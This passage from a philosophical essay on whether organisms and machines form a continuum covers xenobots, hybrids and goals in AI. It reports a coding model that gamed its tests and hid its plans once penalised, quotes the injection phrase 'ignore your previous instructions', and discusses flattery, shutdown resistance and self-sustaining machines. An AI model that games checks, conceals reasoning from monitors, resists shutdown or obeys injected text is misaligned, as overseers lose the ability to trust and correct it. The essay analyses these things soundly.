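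The comparison fits in that the change outlasts the treatment. It fits less well in that a user who edits a document decides what it will say, whereas every worm received the same octanol treatment and only a quarter grew two heads. Octanol also works by temporarily disconnecting cells, which is more like unplugging cables than typing.

In xenobots, surgery changed the body but not the DNA. Bongard and Levin say this inverts ordinary programming, in which people change the software and keep the hardware. But this argument treats DNA as software, while the flatworm argument treats the genome as a specification of hardware. They also say that the flatworms demonstrate "a sharp distinction" between the builder and its data, and that xenobots call this distinction into question. By 2023 they had moved closer to the flatworm version, describing the ordinary frog egg in *There's Plenty of Room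 Right Here* as hardware that can produce either a tadpole or a xenobot, depending on its surroundings.

They propose treating the contrast as a matter of degree. A living system is "software reprogrammable" to the extent that signals and experiences can change what it does, without surgery or gene editing. Researchers can measure this, which makes it more useful than an argument about where the software is. It also ranks the two experiments differently from the way the 2021 paper presents them. Carving a xenobot changes the hardware, so it gives little evidence of how far signals alone could reprogram frog cells.

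### A flight controller made of neurons

Hybrids are the cases most likely to blur the line between living and non-living things. Bongard and Levin's examples include one that Thomas DeMarse and Karl Dockendorf described in 2005 in *Adaptive Flight Control with Living Neuronal Networks on Microelectrode Arrays*. They grew rat brain cells on a grid of electrodes and connected the grid to a flight simulator. A computer measured how far the simulated aircraft had strayed from level flight and set the strength of its correction according to how strongly the neurons responded to electrical pulses. Bursts of rapid stimulation changed the neurons' responses, and therefore the corrections, until the aircraft flew straight and level.

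The neurons did the job that weights do in an artificial network. The whole system had a goal in the cybernetic sense, since it worked to return the aircraft to level flight. But DeMarse and Dockendorf chose that goal, and a crash would not have harmed the neurons, which depended on the laboratory for food and warmth no matter how well the aircraft flew.

### The hybrid argument

Bongard and Levin imagine a smooth range of beings with every possible mixture of biological and engineered parts. Their argument comes to this:

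1. Engineers can combine living and engineered parts in one working system, in any proportion.
2. No particular proportion marks the point at which an organism becomes a machine.
3. Therefore organisms and machines are not two sharply separate kinds.

The first premise is partly a forecast, because most of the possible hybrids don't exist yet. Existing ones include people with implants and small cultures of cells attached to electronics. Bongard and Levin say that nobody knows of a limit in principle to such combinations, but that doesn't establish that every combination would work.

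The second premise is plausible, but the conclusion counts only against someone who thinks the border between organisms and machines must be exact. An organicist can accept a vague border and still hold that self-maintenance explains the difference between a frog and a clock. Similarly, nobody can name the minute at which day becomes night, but the position of the sun explains the difference between noon and midnight.

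Measuring by proportion is also open to Hanna's objection that a mixture presupposes a distinction between its ingredients, because Bongard and Levin describe the parts as "uncontroversially biological" or "obviously machines". They would answer that the parts work together so closely that the whole is hard to classify, just as machine-like molecular motors together make up a living cell.

That answer would be convincing for a system whose living and engineered parts made and repaired one another. In the hybrids that exist, we can usually tell which parts maintain which. A patient's body repairs the tissue around a pacemaker, but a surgeon has to replace the pacemaker when its battery runs down. Bongard and Levin imagine swarms of cyborgs that rebuild their biological and artificial components, and ask where anyone could draw a line between the two. If engineers built such a system, Nicholson's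 test of self-maintenance would count the artificial parts as parts of an organism. That would seriously undermine any view that ties life to a particular material, but not the test itself.

A hybrid might also owe whatever agency it has to its living part. Bongard and Levin anticipate this, writing that even if only biological material can have real preferences and understanding, adding living tissue to electronics would produce a hybrid, "presumably conferring all of those features onto the system". But the features of the living part may not extend to the whole system. A driver who wants to go to the coast doesn't give the car that desire, even though we may say that car and driver together are heading there. A brain implant is much more closely coupled to its user than a car is to its driver, so it may be right to treat person and implant as one agent. It still wouldn't follow that the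 implant, or a similar device with no person attached, could be an agent.

Bongard and Levin make a similar judgement when they rank a smart prosthetic limb as less robotic than a self-driving car, because a human mostly controls the limb. They base this ranking on where the control comes from, even though the person and the limb form one system.

### Do xenobots have agency?

Whether a xenobot is an agent depends on what agency requires. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) set out a general theory that separates four conditions people often conflate. A system has autonomy if it regenerates the structures that keep it going while matter and energy pass through it. It is goal-directed if it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive. It has agency if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. It is open-ended if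 it can change the range of things it can sense, do and aim for.

A xenobot partly meets these standards. It heals, and its cells run their own chemistry, which counts towards autonomy, but it cannot feed and runs out of energy within weeks. Closing a wound may count as goal-directed, although Kriegman points out that a model of sticky particles with no goal also reproduces the healing. None of the experiments shows a xenobot anticipating anything. Replication is not evidence of anticipation either, since the parents push cells together as a side effect of swimming.

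López-Díaz and Gershenson set no fixed order in which systems must meet the four conditions, and some systems cannot be ranked against each other. This is hard to reconcile with a single line from machines to organisms, but it is compatible with Bongard and Levin's more careful statement that the continuum has several axes. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept Nicholson's contrast between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose, but they treat it as one measure among several, which cannot by itself separate every organism from every possible machine.

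## Agency and goals in AI

Bongard and Levin draw their continuum as a map with two axes. One runs from designed to evolved, and the other measures how much autonomy a system has. The map applies at every level of organisation, so a system can have one position as a collection of cells, another as an individual and a third as a member of a swarm. In one of their examples, cells with predictable engineered circuits make up an evolved, intelligent individual, which belongs to a swarm of evolved and designed members.

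A language model is hard to place on this map because neither "designed" nor "evolved" describes training well, and because its autonomy depends on how people use it. The same model can do nothing until someone writes to it or, when run in a loop with access to a computer, work for hours unsupervised. The map also has no axis for whose ends a system serves, the property that matters most to Nicholson.

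### Moving a block and signalling a robot

Persuadability is Bongard and Levin's scale of how a system can be controlled. A mechanical clock is at one end, because people can change it only by physically altering it. Systems that respond to signals, or to rewards and punishments, are in the middle. Systems that change their long-term goals when someone gives them a reason are at the far end. Bongard and Levin suggest measuring persuadability by comparing the energy or effort of an intervention with the change in behaviour it produces. For example, someone has to push a 200 kg block of aluminium to move it, but a 200 kg robot may need only a simple signal, and a person or a complex AI system could be given a reason to go somewhere next week.

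Some illustrative figures, which are not from the paper, show the size of the difference. Suppose the block has to slide 10 metres over a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The work required is

W = μmgd = 0.5 × 200 × 9.8 × 10 = 9,800 joules.

A radio message sent at 0.1 watts for a hundredth of a second uses 0.001 joules, about ten million times less. The robot's battery supplies the energy for the trip.

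However, a light switch has nearly as high an energy ratio. Pressing it with a force of one newton over five millimetres takes 0.005 joules, and a 10-watt lamp left on for an hour then uses 36,000 joules, about seven million times as much. Yet nobody would say that we persuade the lamp. The ratio measures amplification, which engineered devices have long provided.

To separate the robot from the switch, the scale has to account for what the message can specify and what the system does when something gets in the way. A switch has two settings, whereas a robot can receive any of thousands of destinations, and a good one will drive round a chair in its path. The far end of the scale must also test whether the response depends on the quality of the reason. A language model that abandons its task because a web page contains the words "ignore your previous instructions" takes almost no energy to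 redirect, but nobody has given it a reason to change course. If it responds equally to good and bad arguments, it is easy to control but not persuadable in Bongard and Levin's sense.

Bongard and Levin name a second variable, the system's "causal closure", which is roughly how far the system itself produces and sustains the processes behind its behaviour. They don't explain how to weigh closure against the energy needed to redirect the system, and the two measures can give opposite results. For example, a language model takes very little energy to redirect but has almost no closure, while a bacterium has a great deal of closure but nobody can reason with it.

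### Goals that nobody wrote down

Bongard and Levin make only a few direct claims about goals in AI. They say that AI systems acquire and modify goals, and they suggest that analysing the most sophisticated machines in terms of motivations, beliefs and goals may predict their behaviour better than starting from their parts. They want short, testable predictions about how autonomous machines will act near people, partly as a basis for law and regulation. When they mention perverse instantiation, in which a system meets the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend, they present it as an example of unpredictability and a potentially useful way of designing machines, not as a danger.

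These remarks suggest a warning for AI safety. If a system gets its goals from training, nobody can find out what they are by reading the objective its designers wrote down.

Bongard and Levin's source for perverse instantiation is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), in which Joel Lehman and colleagues collected stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. In one, the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by speed, hoping they would learn to walk. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that moved fast by falling over. The scoring rule didn't capture what Sims wanted. But the tower has no goal of moving fast, even in the cybernetic sense, since it would do nothing if someone propped it up. Perverse instantiation shows that the result was unintended, but more evidence is needed to show that the system pursues a different goal.

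Some of that evidence comes from language models. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that OpenAI was training to write software and rewarding when its code passed a set of tests. The model learned to make the program exit before all the tests had run, which the grader counted as success, and to have tests skipped. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that a real solution would be hard and that the tests checked only one function, so it planned to make that function always report success. When the researchers trained the model heavily with a penalty for writing down such plans, it left them out but kept cheating.

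Unlike the tower, this model adapted its method to the tests it faced, so it is reasonable to attribute a goal to it in the cybernetic sense. But the episode doesn't show which goal it had. The model might have been working to pass tests, to do whatever earns a reward, or to finish with little effort. These goals would produce much the same behaviour during training but different behaviour elsewhere, so researchers have to vary the situation to tell them apart, as they would with an animal.

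In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness more narrowly, as how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks in a simulated world of blocks. They first measured each model on the separate skills a task needed, then estimated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. Most of the models did worse than estimated, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference.

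This usefully separates a model that can't do something from one that doesn't try. But the researchers supplied the goal, so a model pursuing a different one would get a low score, and the researchers could not tell from the score what that other goal was.

### Does a sorting program have goals?

Levin's group has looked for unprogrammed goals in a much simpler system. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) used bubble, insertion and selection sort, three textbook methods for putting a list of numbers in order. Normally one program inspects the list and moves the numbers, but in this experiment each of 100 numbers ran its own copy of a rule. Under the bubble rule, for example, a number swaps places with its left neighbour if it is the smaller of the two, and with its right neighbour if it is the larger. The group meant this as a model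 of how organs reach their places in a developing body.

Zhang and colleagues then "froze" some numbers so that they no longer moved when the rule required it. The distributed versions ended with fewer numbers out of order than the ordinary programs did. With one frozen number that its neighbours could still push aside, the distributed bubble sort left an average of zero numbers out of order, and with three it left an average of 2.64. A sorted list is therefore a goal in the cybernetic sense that Zhang and colleagues adopt, although it was the programmers who put that goal there.

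The group also reports "delayed gratification", in which the list becomes less ordered for a while before it improves. They measured it with an index that compares each recovery with the dip before it:

D = (gain − loss) / loss

With three frozen numbers instead of none, the average index rose from 0.24 to 0.37 for the distributed bubble sort and from 1.10 to 1.19 for insertion sort. Selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that two of the rules backtrack more when they meet obstacles. The index is weak evidence for this, because a larger recovery after a dip also raises it. They acknowledge that the code has no step for checking whether a move helped.

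Their most surprising claim comes from lists in which each number was randomly assigned one of two sorting rules. The code doesn't give a number any information about its neighbour's rule. Yet partway through the sorting, numbers with the same rule were next to each other more often than in control lists, where both labels stood for the same rule. The proportion of neighbours with matching rules started and finished at 0.5.

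| Rules mixed | Highest proportion, different rules | Highest proportion, control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The difference is statistically significant, but in two of the three mixtures most of the rise above 0.5 also occurs in the control. Differences in efficiency could explain much of the rest. Sorting a list takes about 1,100 swaps with the selection rule alone, against roughly 2,450 with bubble and 2,480 with insertion. Numbers assigned the faster rule may reach their places first and sit together until the others reach theirs. The group also tested lists with ten copies each of the values 1 to 10, so that clusters no longer had to break up for the list to be sorted. Clustering then lasted to the end in the two mixtures that included selection, but not in the mixture of bubble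 and insertion. The group accepts that differences in efficiency can explain this.

Even so, they suggest that the numbers may "aim for a specific parameter value" of clustering. By their own definition, showing this would require evidence that the list restores its clusters after something disturbs them. They removed an obstacle to clustering but did not break clusters up to see whether they formed again. Until someone does, clustering is better described as a side effect.

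The same test applies to language models. Suppose a model flatters its users because flattery earned high scores in training. If its developers block the usual compliments and it finds other ways to please, it has a goal in the cybernetic sense. The flattery was probably a habit if it just stops. Passing this test wouldn't make the model an agent by every standard. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, and that the concept of agency stops being useful if having any preferred state is enough to qualify.

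### Whose goals are they?

Organicists object that an AI system's goals are not its own. The objection starts from Nicholson's intrinsic purpose, an end that arises within a system and serves that system's continuation. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, credits Nicholson with the point and applies it to language models. Johannes Jaeger, who works in the philosophy department of the University of Vienna, reasons roughly as follows:

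1. An agent can set goals of its own.
2. An organism can do this because it manufactures itself. It must work constantly to stay alive, so staying alive is its first goal, and nobody gave it that goal.
3. An algorithm does no work to persist. People can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting its performance.
4. Its objective, its data and the computer it runs on all come from outside.
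5. It therefore acts on behalf of the people who supply them, and is not an agent.

The second step depends on a kind of circular organisation. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold correctly only in the cell's regulated interior, and the membrane that maintains this interior is made of those proteins and fats. Each process limits and channels the others, and none would last long alone. Jaeger draws on the same work on closure that Bongard and Levin cite for their second variable. He accepts that a computer can simulate such a loop, but the simulation would not build the chips it runs on the way a cell's enzymes help to build the cell.

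Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein, organicists at Levin's university, Tufts, reach a similar conclusion in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025). They say that an agent must maintain itself and change its surroundings to its own benefit. It must also be able to fail, which raises the question of whether an AI system or its creator judges if the system has succeeded. They argue that when machines seem to have agency, it is the agency of the people who made them.

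Soto and Sonnenschein also claim that agency cannot be separated from the materials of living things. They go further than Nicholson, who allows that a synthetic system could have intrinsic purpose if it maintained itself. Their reason is that organisms' functions depend closely on what they are made of. Even if that is true of every organism we know, it doesn't show that no other material could support agency.

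The objection's premise about self-maintenance is correct for today's AI, since language models depend on people for chips and electricity. Hybrids of living tissue and machinery don't change this, because a system with no living tissue has no living part that could give it agency. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that current AI systems have intrinsic purpose.

The last step of Jaeger's argument is weaker. When OpenAI's model made programs exit before the tests ran, it was acting neither for the engineers, who wanted working software, nor for its own continuation. Jaeger answers that people still provide the objective, though implicitly and indirectly. This explains where the behaviour came from, but not whom it serves. Such an acquired goal fits neither half of Nicholson's distinction, since it serves neither a maker or user nor the system itself. One could call it a malfunction,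 as when a clock runs fast, except that the model, unlike a clock, can look for a way around the repair.

In 2023 Jaeger also called it "extremely unlikely" that artificial general intelligence would come from the kind of AI research being done at the time. This forecast should be judged separately from his other claims. He listed seven abilities that general intelligence requires and thought only three of them, reasoning, problem-solving and learning, could be properly formalised. The other four were common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and creating new ways of representing knowledge. He granted that algorithms could outperform people at well-defined tasks, including long mathematical proofs.

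Jaeger's prediction about what AI can do has aged badly. By December 2026 AI agents often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, usually starting from requests that leave out a good deal. AI has also proved famous conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades, which takes more than carrying out many steps correctly. Jaeger could reply that these systems still don't set their own goals, and so don't have general intelligence as he defines it. But then his prediction follows largely from his definition and gives little information about capability. The argument about self-maintenance doesn't depend on the prediction, but AI's record does undermine Jaeger's assumption that a system without an organism's kind of agency must remain a narrow tool.

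Levin rejects the divide between organisms and machines on which the objection rests. Levin (2026), in *Ingressing Minds*, proposes that a non-physical realm of patterns, ranging from mathematical truths to kinds of minds, helps shape both living things and machines. Levin starts from the idea that some facts, such as the distribution of prime numbers, are not physical and would stay the same whatever the constants of physics were. Levin's *A short argument on Platonic Space* (2026) concludes that there are "no truly dumb machines". This goes well beyond the pluralism of Levin's 2025 essay, which treated "machine" as a choice of tools. Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) quotes Levin as saying that none of his unpopular positions has met with more pushback. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne, in *More wrongheaded non-naturalism in biology* (2026),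 calls the theory untestable, while admitting to not having read the paper. Levin maintains that it can drive new research. Even if the theory is true, it does little to answer the organicists, because a fact about prime numbers can affect what a machine does without the machine having any stake in the result. It also doesn't tell us which goals a particular AI system has, and in an earlier essay for Noema, *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, Levin called it premature to say where any given AI belongs on the spectrum.

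### Harm without intrinsic purpose

Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that the pressing problem is harm from AI that is "totally attributable to human agency", meaning that of designers and users. Jaeger likewise sees the danger in deceptive uses of narrow tools. All three are right that people remain responsible for what they build and release. But an engineer may be entirely to blame for a system's behaviour without having foreseen it.

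A self-steering torpedo has no intrinsic purpose, but it can still sink a ship. A system needs only to keep working towards a bad outcome when people try to prevent it to do harm by pursuing a goal. It may even resist being switched off without valuing its own existence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone has turned it off. A capable system could infer this from the task alone, without a metabolism or a drive to survive.

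Intrinsic purpose would add a different danger. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that the nearer threat is a machine with the agency of a simple organism, which need not be intelligent. If machines could gather their own energy and produce their replacements, they might spread like an invasive species, and they would still have something to do after any task had ended. Hossaini proposes engineering standards to stop machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits of digital systems to detect any that have begun sustaining themselves. The audits might well detect a machine that gathers its own energy, but they would miss a language model that cheats on its tests, because it uses the same electricity supply as a model that doesn't cheat.
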